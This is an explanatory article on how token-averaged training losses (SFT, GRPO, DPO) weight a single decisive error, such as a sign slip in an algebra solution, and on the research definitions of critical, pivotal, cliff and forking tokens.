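# Token-averaged training losses and the single decisive error in a long answer

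## How a language model is graded one token at a time

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece, or token. Developers train such models mostly on existing text. At each position, they score the probability the model gave to the token that came next, then average the scores over the whole text. This average weights all positions equally, even though one wrong sign early in a worked mathematics solution can invalidate everything after it, while a different choice of verb does no harm. Researchers have therefore asked whether an averaged score places enough emphasis on the few places where an answer goes wrong, and have proposed many ways to emphasize them more.

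A small algebra problem makes the difficulty concrete. The task is to solve 3 − 2(x + 1) = 7, and a correct solution reads:

> Expand the bracket: 3 − 2x − 2 = 7. Simplify: 1 − 2x = 7. Subtract 1 from both sides: −2x = 6. So x = −3.

The second minus sign in "3 − 2x − 2" is easy to get wrong. The −2 in front of the bracket multiplies the 1 as well as the x, and someone who forgets this may write + 2 instead. The next lines then become 5 − 2x = 7 and −2x = 2, which gives x = −1. Every step after the slip is correct algebra, but it starts from a wrong line.

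### From scores to a written token

Models read and write text in tokens. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a token as a word or part of a word. Digits, punctuation marks and mathematical symbols are tokens too. Different models split text in different places, but if each word, number, letter and symbol counts as one token, the solution above has 40 tokens and the crucial minus is the ninth. The model writes from left to right. It picks a token, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities from the longer text and picks again. So if it picks a plus sign as the ninth token, it computes the probabilities for every later token from text that includes that plus sign.

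The probabilities start out as raw scores. For each token in its vocabulary (GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had 50,257) the network produces a real number, the logit. A function with the name softmax turns the logits z into probabilities by raising *e* to each of them and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose that only three tokens are serious candidates for the ninth place. With invented logits, the calculation gives:

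| Candidate | Logit | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| − | 3.0 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| + | 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| = | −1.0 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes the correct sign, the minus, every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would write the plus in about 27 attempts out of 100, even though the model ranks the minus first. Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy text tends to be bland and repetitive, which is why sampling is more common. The last column shows the effect of temperature, a number by which the software divides all the logits before the softmax. Values below 1 shift probability towards the most probable token.

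Token entropy measures how spread out the probabilities at one position are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when a single token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. For the table's third column it is 0.64 nats (the unit used with the natural logarithm), which is high for mathematical text. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured a million tokens from chains of thought, the step-by-step working that models write out before an answer, and found that 80% of them had an entropy below 0.672. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that most tokens have low entropy and a few have high entropy. In its two large collections of worked mathematics, the top 0.5% of tokens had entropies of roughly 1.6 or more.

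Low entropy doesn't guarantee that a model is right, though. Suppose the correct sign in an equation is minus. A model that gives the plus sign a probability of 0.99 and the minus sign 0.01 has an entropy of only 0.06, but it will get the equation wrong nearly every time.

### The loss of one token, and the mean of many

To grade a prediction, one needs to know which token should have come next. In training, that is simply the token that stands in the reference text. The cross-entropy loss of one token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

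$$\ell_t = -\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the question, y_t is the reference token at position t, and y_{<t} is the sequence of reference tokens before it. The loss rises steeply as the probability approaches zero, from 0.01 nats at a probability of 0.99 to 0.69 at 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01.

The name "cross-entropy" comes from a longer formula, which sums over the whole vocabulary and compares the model's probabilities with the "true" ones. The training text supplies only one next token, so the "true" distribution gives that token a probability of 1 and every other token 0, which leaves a single term in the sum. Thomas (2025), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 20*, points out that this certainty is odd. After "the fat cat sat on the", "mat" is likely, but "lap" would also do. Models learn the spread of reasonable continuations only because other training texts contain the other words.

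The loss at each position depends only on the probability the model gives the reference token, so it doesn't distinguish a harmless synonym from a mistake that ruins the answer. In the algebra problem, the first reference token is "Expand", but "Open" would have served just as well. If the model gives 0.72 to "Expand" and nearly all the rest to "Open", the loss at that position is 0.33. At the ninth position, the reference token is a minus, and a plus would make the answer wrong. If the model gives 0.72 to the minus and nearly all the rest to the plus, the loss is also 0.33.

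For a text of T tokens, the training loss is the mean:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the token losses add up to minus the logarithm of the text's probability. Lowering the loss therefore makes the exact wording of the reference text more probable.

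Training does this by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the network's parameters, each in the direction that reduces the loss. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, give the derivative of the loss at a single position with respect to each token's logit. It is p − 1 for the reference token and p for every other token, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. For the numbers in the table, the derivative is −0.28 for the minus, 0.27 for the plus and 0.01 for the equals sign. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it raises the logit of the minus and lowers the other two, the plus much more than the equals sign. The same rule applies at all 40 positions. Ruan and colleagues object to this uniformity because they think only a small fraction of tokens decides whether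 a solution is correct.

### Learning by copying

Developers apply this loss in two stages. In pretraining, they apply it to enormous amounts of text, mainly from the web. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they apply it to a much smaller collection of questions or instructions, each with a good response for the model to reproduce. The documentation for Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a public training library, describes the usual arrangement. When the data come as pairs of prompt and response, the software by default leaves the prompt out of the loss and reports the average over the remaining tokens during training. In the example, those are the 40 tokens of the solution.

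Both stages use teacher forcing: the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, whatever it predicted earlier. Jurafsky and Martin compare training to a guessing game that goes back to the information theorist Claude Shannon, in which a player guesses a passage word by word and hears the correct word after each wrong guess before continuing. If the model gives the plus sign a higher probability than the minus sign in ninth place, it incurs a loss for that position, but the next prediction is still based on text containing the correct minus sign, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake.

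The training loss does not depend on whether the model's final answer is right, so a model with a lower loss can get a problem wrong that a model with a higher loss gets right. Consider two imaginary models. Model A assigns a probability of 0.99 to every token of the reference solution except the ninth, where it assigns 0.4 to the minus sign and 0.6 to the plus sign. Its mean loss is 0.033. Model B assigns 0.9 to every token, including the ninth, and its mean loss is 0.105, about three times as high. With greedy decoding, model B reproduces the correct solution, while model A writes the plus sign and, if its algebra is sound from there on, arrives at the wrong answer, x = −1.

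(The comparison is rigged, of course: real models do not spread their uncertainty so neatly. But nothing in the formula rules it out.)

### Learning from the model's own answers

The alternative to copying is to let the model answer and then judge what it wrote. A rollout is an answer, or the rest of one from some point on, that the model samples itself. An outcome reward is one score for a whole rollout. In mathematics it is usually 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters so that rollouts with high rewards become more probable. Unlike the cross-entropy loss, this reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, so the wrong answer x = −1 gets a reward of 0 however fluent the working is.

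A widely used method of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's reward becomes an "advantage", a measure of how much better or worse it did than the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model solves the equation four times, and three solutions are right while the fourth has the plus sign. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. GRPO assigns each solution's advantage to every token in it. Training pushes down the probability of the plus sign in the fourth solution, but it applies the same coefficient to "Expand the bracket" and to all the valid algebra after the slip. The full method also limits how much credit one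 update can draw from a change in a token's probability, and it penalises drift from a fixed reference model. If all four solutions are right, or all four are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out.

The original version of GRPO also averages, first over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, so a token in a short answer counts more than one in a long answer. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most training libraries now divide the summed loss by the total number of tokens in the group instead. Both methods spread the credit or blame for an answer equally among its tokens.

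*DeepSeekMath* describes SFT and GRPO with the same formula. Both methods take the direction that would make each token more probable, multiply it by a coefficient for that token, and average the results over tokens to get the update. The coefficient is 1 for every token in SFT, while in GRPO it depends mainly on how the whole answer scored.

*On-Policy Distillation*, an essay from the company Thinking Machines, gives the example of a model that answers an arithmetic question with "21". The reward shows that 21 is wrong, but not whether the model did the operations in the wrong order or made a mistake in the arithmetic itself. The essay compares this to learning chess without a coach, only from the results of one's own games.

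Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from pairs of answers to the same question. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised it so that developers could train on human preferences without reinforcement learning, but in mathematics the pair can just as well be a correct and an incorrect solution. Write π for the model in training and π_ref for a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT. The gain g of an answer y measures how much more or less probable that answer has become since training began:

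$$g(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

With y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, the loss for one pair is:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

The function σ maps any number into the range between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss keeps the new model close to the reference model. When the two models are identical, both gains are zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer's gain rises relative to the rejected answer's. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is largest for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. But the formula uses the probabilities of whole answers, so the pair shows that one solution is better than the other without labeling the ninth token.

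The standard methods either grade a reference text token by token, without regard to the result, or grade the result and apply that grade to the whole answer. If a single token makes an answer wrong, does the training signal reflect the error, and does training correct it?

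## How small one wrong token is in the average, and whether it still gets corrected

The worry about averaged losses rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The training loss is a mean over all T tokens of an answer.
2. A single token can decide whether the answer is right.
3. That token's share of the mean is tiny.
4. A token with a tiny share of the loss gets little correction.

If all four premises hold, the error survives training. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) defends a strong version of this argument. It claims that training concentrates on easy, frequent tokens, and that the critical ones are "drowned out" before the model can learn them. The second premise is true of the minus sign in the algebra problem, but it would take experiments to find out how often real answers depend on one token like that. The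 other three premises can be checked mostly with arithmetic.

### A thousand tokens and one sign

Take an answer of 1,000 tokens. For 800 of them grammar or algebra leaves no real choice, and the model gives each a probability of 0.99. Another 199 are free wording, where several words would do and the one in the reference text gets 0.3. The last token is a sign that has to be a minus, and the model gives the minus only 0.2. (These are invented numbers, but the split loosely follows the entropy measurements in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*.)

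| Tokens | Number | Probability | Loss of each | Sum of losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain | 800 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 8.0 | 3.2% |
| Free wording | 199 | 0.3 | 1.204 | 239.6 | 96.1% |
| The sign | 1 | 0.2 | 1.609 | 1.6 | 0.65% |

The mean loss is 0.249 nats. If the model learns to give the correct sign a probability of 0.99, the mean falls by 0.0016 nats, which is too little to see on the training curve.

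It is tempting to blame the length of the answer, but length does little here. Suppose the other 999 tokens all stood at 0.999. The answer would be exactly as long, and the sign's share would be 62%. Or keep the 800 near-certain tokens and delete the wording: the share goes to 17%. Doubling the near-certain tokens to 1,600, on the other hand, only takes it from 0.65% to 0.63%. Uncertain wording does nearly all the diluting, and long answers dilute an error mainly because they tend to contain more of it. So the third premise is right about a chatty solution and wrong about a terse derivation by a confident model. (In the confident case the mean is only 0.0026 nats, so the sign has a large share of very little.)

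### Which tokens share a denominator

Dividing by T shrinks all 1,000 tokens' losses by the same factor, so it doesn't make the sign's loss smaller relative to the others. A developer can cancel that factor by raising the learning rate, which sets how far each gradient moves the parameters. Adam, the usual optimizer, cancels most of it anyway, because it divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe, skips the division and uses the sum of the token losses.

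A denominator that differs between tokens changes their relative weights. Suppose a batch contains the 1,000-token answer and the 40-token algebra solution. If the software averages over all tokens at once, every token has a weight of 1/1,040. If it averages within each answer first and then over the two answers, a token in the long answer has a weight of 1/2,000 and a token in the short one 1/80, which is 25 times as much. The second method gives the sign in the long answer about half the weight it has under the first. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same comparison for reinforcement learning, with answers of five and ten tokens whose losses add up to 14 and 19. The batch loss is 2.35 when each answer counts equally and 2.2 when each token does.

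Both conventions are in current use, sometimes in the same training run. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) begins supervised fine-tuning with the average over all output tokens, then switches to an average per conversation so that long outputs dominate less. The switch may well be sensible overall, but it gives even less weight to an isolated error deep in a long solution.

Developers can also weight tokens unequally by accident. To save memory, training software often splits a batch into mini-batches, and a common bug is to average the loss within each mini-batch and then average those means. A token then counts for more if its mini-batch has few response tokens. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the bug in three widely used libraries. verl fixed it in November 2025, but OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory still had it in April 2026. The paper traces the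 bug to pretraining code, where the mean of means equals the mean over all tokens because packing gives every mini-batch the same number of tokens. Fixing it gave a measurable but modest improvement. Ruan and colleagues ran their fine-tuning in OpenRLHF, so the uniform loss they criticize may not have weighted tokens quite equally in their baseline.

### From share of the loss to share of the gradient

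Gradient descent never uses the value of the mean loss. It uses the derivatives, and a token's share of those can differ from its share of the loss. With logits z and reference token y, the rule from the algebra problem (p − 1 for the reference token, p for every other) reads

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = y]$$

The loss is −z_y plus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, and the derivative of that logarithm with respect to z_i is p_i. The gradient with respect to the logits is therefore the model's predicted probabilities minus a "one-hot" target, which puts all its probability on the reference token. For the reference token, the gradient has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token.

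In the example, the 800 near-certain tokens contribute 8.0 to the sum of these sizes, the wording contributes 139.3 and the sign 0.8. The sign's share of the summed gradient on the reference tokens' logits is 0.54%, a little below its share of the loss. In the second case, with the other 999 tokens at 0.999, the sign accounts for about 44% of the summed gradient and 62% of the loss. The shares differ because cross-entropy has no upper limit, while 1 − p can't exceed 1. If the model gave the minus sign a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.2, the loss at that position would be nearly six times as large, but the derivative would rise only from 0.8 to about 1.0.

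Shen and colleagues claim, in a formula, that easy tokens have much larger expected gradients than hard ones. For single tokens this is backwards: a token predicted with probability 0.99 has a derivative of 0.01, while the neglected sign has one of 0.8. The claim could still hold for totals, since the derivatives of the 800 easy tokens add up to ten times that of the sign, but those of the wording tokens add up to 174 times. A hard, decisive token is therefore outweighed mostly by other hard tokens that don't affect whether the answer is right.

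All this concerns logits, but training changes parameters, and the same parameters produce the logits at every position. Converting a logit gradient into a parameter gradient requires multiplying by the Jacobian, which lists how much each logit changes with each parameter. *ProFit* (2026) proves for SFT that the lower bound on the parameter gradient rises as the reference token becomes less probable. The proof assumes that the Jacobian has full row rank, which means roughly that some change in the parameters can produce any given change in the logits.

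Measurements support this, though they come from reinforcement learning. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on logic puzzles and sorted the tokens into four groups by probability. The size of a token's gradient over all the model's parameters was roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. When they updated the model on only the tokens with a probability below 0.25, the probabilities of all the tokens shifted in nearly the same pattern as in a full update. The high-probability tokens moved more in this update than in one that used only tokens above 0.75. Lv, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *GMTS*, found a similar relation with entropy in Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Within one answer, gradient size rises with token entropy, roughly linearly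 when both are on logarithmic scales. They also found that most tokens in the answers were nearly certain, so their gradients were near zero.

GRPO and SFT multiply each token's gradient by different coefficients, but both gradients contain the factor 1 − p, so there is no reason to expect SFT to give an improbable sign too little gradient.

*Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) still describes a problem here. Among frequent tokens, operators, brackets and variable names had the highest average probability, and one slip in these can ruin a solution. Replaceable words such as "particular" and "location" had the lowest, so training produces its largest gradients on them. This is true on average, but we can't tell much about the minus sign that goes wrong from an average over all minus signs. Where the model assigns a correct minus sign a probability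 of 0.2, the gradient is as large as for any unexpected word.

### A steady push against noise

The original argument is that the mean loss neither reveals the error to someone reading the loss nor corrects it. The first point is hard to dispute, since the error changes the mean by only 0.0016 nats. The second doesn't follow from the first, because the optimizer computes a separate derivative at every position and doesn't rely on a visible change in the average.

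The main objection to the fourth premise starts from what happens over many training texts. Suppose that in some context 30% of the texts continue with "Expand", and that the model gives "Expand" a probability of 0.3. When the word turns up, the derivative on its logit is −0.7. In the other 70% of texts it is +0.3. The average is 0.3 × (−0.7) + 0.7 × 0.3, which is zero. More generally, if a fraction q_i of the texts continue with token i, the expected derivative is

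$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i}\right] = p_i - q_i$$

and it vanishes wherever the model already matches the data. The free wording that made up 96% of the loss can thus exert no lasting push at all. The sign is different. The texts have a minus every time, the model gives it 0.2, and the derivative is −0.8 on every visit.

So wording adds noise, and noise accumulates more slowly than a steady push. Suppose, pessimistically, that all 199 wording tokens act on the same parameter as the sign, independently and just as strongly. Their combined effect in one answer has a standard deviation of √(199 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 6.5. After n answers with the same error, the noise has grown to 6.5√n, while the push on the sign has grown to 0.8n if it keeps its initial strength. After 10 answers the noise is about 20 and the push is 8. They are equal after about 65 answers, and after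 1,000 the push is 800 and the noise about 204. In a real network, much of the wording will act on other parameters or in unrelated directions, so the push on the sign should usually exceed the noise sooner.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) make the best published case for the pessimistic side in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. They study a task in which a model copies a string of zeros and ones. Using an earlier theorem about Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, they prove that if a model confidently copies some sequence at every length, then for long enough strings it miscopies another sequence that differs by a single bit. They also prove that its mean loss on the wrong copy gets arbitrarily close to its loss on the right one. Their experiments tested Google's Gemma 3 4B and a small Transformer trained on strings of up to 16 bits, using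 strings of zeros and the same strings ending in a one. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the final one collapsed, and the mean losses on the two strings converged.

This clearly shows that the average loss can be small even when the answer contains a fatal error. Veličković and colleagues also conclude that the gradient on the wrongly copied string vanishes, so the model can't learn both strings. In their proof, the gap between prediction and target shrinks to zero at every position. That can't happen at the flipped bit, because the model gives the wrong bit a probability above one half, according to an earlier step in the same paper. The gradient goes to zero because the sum is multiplied by 1/N, which scales every token's contribution equally. If there is a real obstacle to learning both strings, it is the one described by the theorem about what such a Transformer can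 represent at great length, and weighting the loss differently would not remove it.

### Where the argument survives

The objection needs the error to recur, the wording to average out and training to go on long enough. Each of these can fail.

Rare tokens are the plainest case. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) splits the gradient for a rare token's output weights into two terms. One is a background term from all the positions where the model gives the token a little probability, and the other comes from the positions where the token is the correct answer. Early in training the second term often dominates, so a rare token depends on its few appearances. *TIDE* (2026) compares a token that occurs once in the training data with one that occurs about a million times, and estimates that the rare token's input vector accumulates several orders of magnitude less gradient.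 A minus sign is common, but the situation in which the model gets it wrong may be rare. How much that rarity matters depends on how much the model's learning carries over from similar situations. A model that has learned to multiply out −2(x + 1) presumably already knows some of what it needs for −5(y + 3).

Small datasets cause a subtler problem, because the cancellation above assumed fresh texts in which other words turn up in the same context. A fine-tuning set usually contains each exact context once, with one word in it, and a second pass over the data brings the same word again. The "noise" then pushes the model in the same direction each time, and the model memorizes the wording. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) object to the one-hot target on these grounds in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, arguing that strict imitation can make the model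 overconfident and interfere with what it learned in pretraining. *EvoLM* (2025) tested the overall effect of repetition by fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples for between 1 and 32 passes. On problems like those in the training set, results improved up to about 8 passes and then levelled off, but on other kinds of problem they peaked at 2 to 4 passes and then declined. These results fit the explanation above but don't prove it, because the experiment doesn't separate wording from decisive tokens.

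In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of small models on long texts and tracked the loss only on tokens that depend on distant context. They selected tokens that a reference model predicted well from the full text but at least 2 nats worse from a nearby stretch of 4,000 tokens. They used this selection only for evaluation, not to change the training. The loss on these tokens kept falling along a predictable curve as a 1.22-billion-parameter model trained on some 100 billion tokens. Ordinary training therefore does improve these tokens without giving them extra weight, but slowly, and a developer who stops when the overall loss curve looks flat may stop too soon.

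Clipping can also hold back a correction, and the word covers two different operations. Gradient clipping caps the length of a whole batch's gradient. The SFT recipe in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) sets the cap at 1.0. When a batch's gradient exceeds the cap, all of it is scaled down by the same factor, so the sign keeps its share of that batch's gradient but has less influence relative to other batches. This matters most in small batches, where one badly predicted token can make up much of the gradient. A batch in the Nemotron recipe has 32 packed sequences of up to 524,288 tokens each, or nearly 17 million tokens at most, so one sign is unlikely to push the gradient over the cap.

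The other kind is used in reinforcement learning and acts on single tokens. As Lv and colleagues explain, GRPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer, and once the ratio has moved too far in the intended direction, the token's reward gradient becomes zero. According to *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), this mostly affects improbable tokens. With a cap of 1.2, for example, a token with probability 0.01 reaches the cap at 0.012, whereas a token at 0.9 can never reach it, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. A correct but improbable sign can therefore gain only a little probability from each batch of answers.

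An error that training has already mostly corrected may be the hardest to eliminate. Suppose that only the plus and the minus compete, and that each visit moves their logits by a tenth of the derivative. Starting from a probability of 0.2, the minus overtakes the plus after 11 visits, and greedy decoding is right from then on. Reaching 0.99 takes about 520 visits, because the derivative shrinks with the error. At a probability of 0.95 it is only 0.05, and in the pessimistic calculation above, the sign's contribution would then need nearly 17,000 answers to match the noise, instead of 65. The averaged loss is good at removing blatant errors but slow to remove the last few per cent of error probability, which can still do serious damage in a long answer.

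### What a thousandth of a nat is worth

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, give the usual formula for how errors compound. If there is one correct answer of L tokens, and at each of them the model goes wrong with probability ε after a correct beginning, then

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-\varepsilon)^{L}$$

With ε at 0.01, a model has only a 13% chance of getting through 200 tokens without an error. At 0.001, it has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 tokens, and at 0.0001 it has a 90% chance. The mean losses in the last two cases are 0.001 and 0.0001 nats, so a model that usually fails and one that usually succeeds differ by less than a thousandth of a nat.

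Bachmann and Nagarajan note that the formula describes a model that predicts each next token well but still fails to get through a long answer when it writes on its own. The formula assumes that training produces such a predictor, and whether it does is a separate question.

It also treats every wrong token as fatal, which is unrealistic. The model in the table would reproduce its 1,000-token reference text with a probability of about e^−249, but nearly all the departures would be harmless rewordings. More realistically, a 2,000-token answer might contain ten choices that matter. If the model gets each one wrong 5% of the time, it succeeds with probability 0.95^10, about 60%. Together, the ten choices add only 0.00026 nats to the mean loss. Cutting the error rate to 1% would raise the success rate to 90% but lower the mean loss by only about 0.0002 nats.

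These figures assume that the ten errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Success would be 95% if the errors all fell on the same 5% of problems, and 50% if no two fell on the same problem. Recovery would raise any of these numbers. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the formula (1 − ε)^L on these grounds, arguing that errors cluster at a small number of key tokens and that correct lines of reasoning tend to converge. That makes long answers more likely to succeed than the formula suggests, but the mean loss is no better a guide, since the key tokens remain a small part of it.

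This becomes a practical problem when developers choose between models by validation loss, the mean loss on text kept out of training. Like model A in the algebra problem, a model can have the lower loss and still do worse, even when the number of tokens plays no part. Veličković and colleagues analyze a simple case in which a model makes yes-or-no predictions, always with the same confidence. Suppose one such model is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.8. Its mean loss is 0.50 nats. A second model that is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a mean loss of 0.70 nats, because each mistake has a loss of 4.6 nats. The second model would need to be right more than 89% of the time to have the lower loss.

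How often this happens seems to depend on how far the test is from the training data. The same researchers trained a Transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of similar length, copies with lower loss were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between loss and accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation turned positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst losses. *EvoLM* also reports that, for models after fine-tuning, a lower validation perplexity (*e* raised to the mean loss) doesn't reliably mean better problem-solving. Scores from a separate model trained to judge answers tracked accuracy better, with correlations of roughly 0.62 to 0.84 on most tasks. The models in *EvoLM* had at most 4 billion parameters.

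Measuring perplexity on the answer tokens alone can reveal errors that the average over all tokens hides. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) tested Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on arithmetic in texts longer than it could normally handle, using a method that stretches the usable length. At 16,384 tokens, the method cut overall perplexity from over 100 to about 15. But perplexity on the answer digits alone was about 16, which is worse than the 10 that random guessing among the ten digits would give.

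There is also some evidence that loss on well-chosen tokens can track performance closely. *Beyond Exponential Decay* reports a measurement by Fang and colleagues, who introduced the test that Qiao and colleagues later used to find tokens that depend on distant context. About 9% of the tokens in ordinary text passed the test. Perplexity on those tokens had a correlation of about −0.96 with performance on long-text tasks, while perplexity on the other 91% had essentially none. But the test isn't designed to find tokens like the minus sign in the algebra problem, which depends on a bracket a few tokens away.

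## What makes a token decisive

The decisive sign in the algebra problem is easy to spot because the solution has 40 tokens and only one place where an error is likely. In a real solution of several hundred tokens, the decisive token is harder to find, and the mistake a teacher would mark is often not the point where the model's chance of a right answer fell. Researchers therefore track how that chance changes from one token to the next.

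### The chance of still getting it right

The success probability is the chance that a model reaches the correct final answer if it continues from a given point. After a question x and the first t tokens of a solution, it is

$$S_t = P(\text{correct answer} \mid x, y_{\le t})$$

This number depends on the model as well as the text. A strong model may nearly always correctly complete a half-finished solution that a weak one nearly always gets wrong.

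Nobody can add up all the possible continuations, so researchers estimate S_t from rollouts. They let the model finish the solution N times from the same point and calculate the share of right answers. With N = 64, if the true success probability is 0.5, the estimate will usually fall between 0.38 and 0.62. Even if all 64 rollouts fail, the true success probability could still be about 4.5%.

This example uses the algebra problem 3 − 2(x + 1) = 7 and invented probabilities. Nine times out of ten, the model starts by subtracting 3 from both sides, which avoids the awkward sign. Otherwise it starts with "Expand", and at the ninth token it gives 0.72 to the minus and 0.27 to the plus, as before. If it writes the plus, it still recovers one time in ten by simplifying to 1 − 2x, which is what the correct expansion would give. In the solution below, the model doesn't recover and ends with x = −1.

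| The solution so far ends with | Success probability |
|---|---|
| (nothing written yet) | 0.94 |
| Expand | 0.71 |
| the bracket: 3 − 2x | 0.71 |
| + | 0.10 |
| 2 = 7. Simplify: | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.00 |
| − 2x = 7. (and so on to x = −1) | 0.00 |

### One wrong solution, several definitions

A human reader would mark the plus sign as the error token, which is the first incorrect token in the answer. Finding it takes a person or a good automatic grader, and we may not learn much about the model from it, because the model might have corrected the slip two lines later.

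*Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) instead defines the critical token as the first token in a wrong solution after which all 64 rollouts fail, provided the success rate stays below 5% at every later token. In the example, the critical token is the 5, because the model still had a one-in-ten chance of succeeding after the plus sign.

The developers of Microsoft's Phi-4 model used a third notion, the pivotal token, which raises or lowers the success probability by at least a fixed amount. With a threshold of 0.2, "Expand" and the plus are both pivotal here. In the correct solution the minus would be pivotal too, since it raises the success probability from 0.71 to 0.95. Their search for pivotal tokens compares the success probability at the two ends of a solution. If the difference is under the threshold, the search stops. Otherwise it cuts the solution in two and repeats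 the comparison on each piece, down to single tokens. This saves many rollouts, but the search misses a fall and an equal recovery within one piece because they cancel out.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, object that a fixed threshold ignores sampling noise. They also count only falls. A cliff token is one where the estimated success probability drops by more than 0.1 plus a statistical margin:

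$$\hat S_{t-1} - \hat S_t > 0.1 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat S_{t-1}(1-\hat S_{t-1})}{64} + \frac{\hat S_t(1-\hat S_t)}{64}}$$

The square root is the standard error of the difference between the two estimates, and 1.645 is the multiplier for a one-sided test at the 95% level. In practice the threshold lies between 0.18 and 0.24. "Expand" just passes, with a drop of 0.23 against a threshold of 0.20, and the plus sign passes easily. The 5 fails because the estimate before it was only 0.10, so the drop could not reach the threshold.

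Ruan and colleagues start from correct solutions that the model wrote by greedy decoding. At each position, they replace the token with the model's second choice, then its third, and let the model finish greedily each time. If both substitutes lead to a wrong answer, the original token counts as critical, or "counterfactually critical" to distinguish it from Lin's critical tokens. The minus in the correct solution qualifies, but so might the 3 that the model copies from the question, because a 2 or a 4 in its place would make the equation wrong. Because the test chooses substitutes by rank, however improbable, it also flags tokens that the model would almost never get wrong.

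The broadest notion is the forking token, which Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues describe in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). It depends on the distribution of final answers, regardless of whether they are right, so it also applies to questions without a correct answer, such as how a story should end. They look for forks in two ways. The first is a statistical search for sudden changes in the distribution along the text. The second compares the answers that follow each token with those that follow alternatives that had a probability of at least 5%, and reports a fork if the two distributions are far enough apart. By the second test, the plus and the 5 are both forks, but "Expand" is not, because both openings lead mostly to x = −3.

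| Definition | Criterion | Token in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Error token | first false statement | + |
| Critical token (Lin and colleagues) | no success in 64 rollouts, under 5% ever after | 5 |
| Pivotal token (Phi-4) | rise or fall of at least 0.2 | Expand, + |
| Cliff token (Ko and colleagues) | fall of more than 0.1 plus a margin | Expand, + |
| Counterfactually critical token (Ruan and colleagues) | all substitutes fail | − (in the correct solution) |
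| Forking token (Bigelow and colleagues) | a likely alternative changes the answers | +, 5 |

### Where real solutions go wrong

Lin's team tried their definition on 200 wrong solutions by the 8-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama-3. Half were answers to grade-school word problems from GSM8K, and half to harder competition problems from MATH. All but one contained a critical token in the full sense, but the critical token differed from the token that humans had marked as the error in 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions. Even for plain calculation errors, where one would expect the best agreement, the two tokens differed in 57% of GSM8K cases and 80% of MATH cases.

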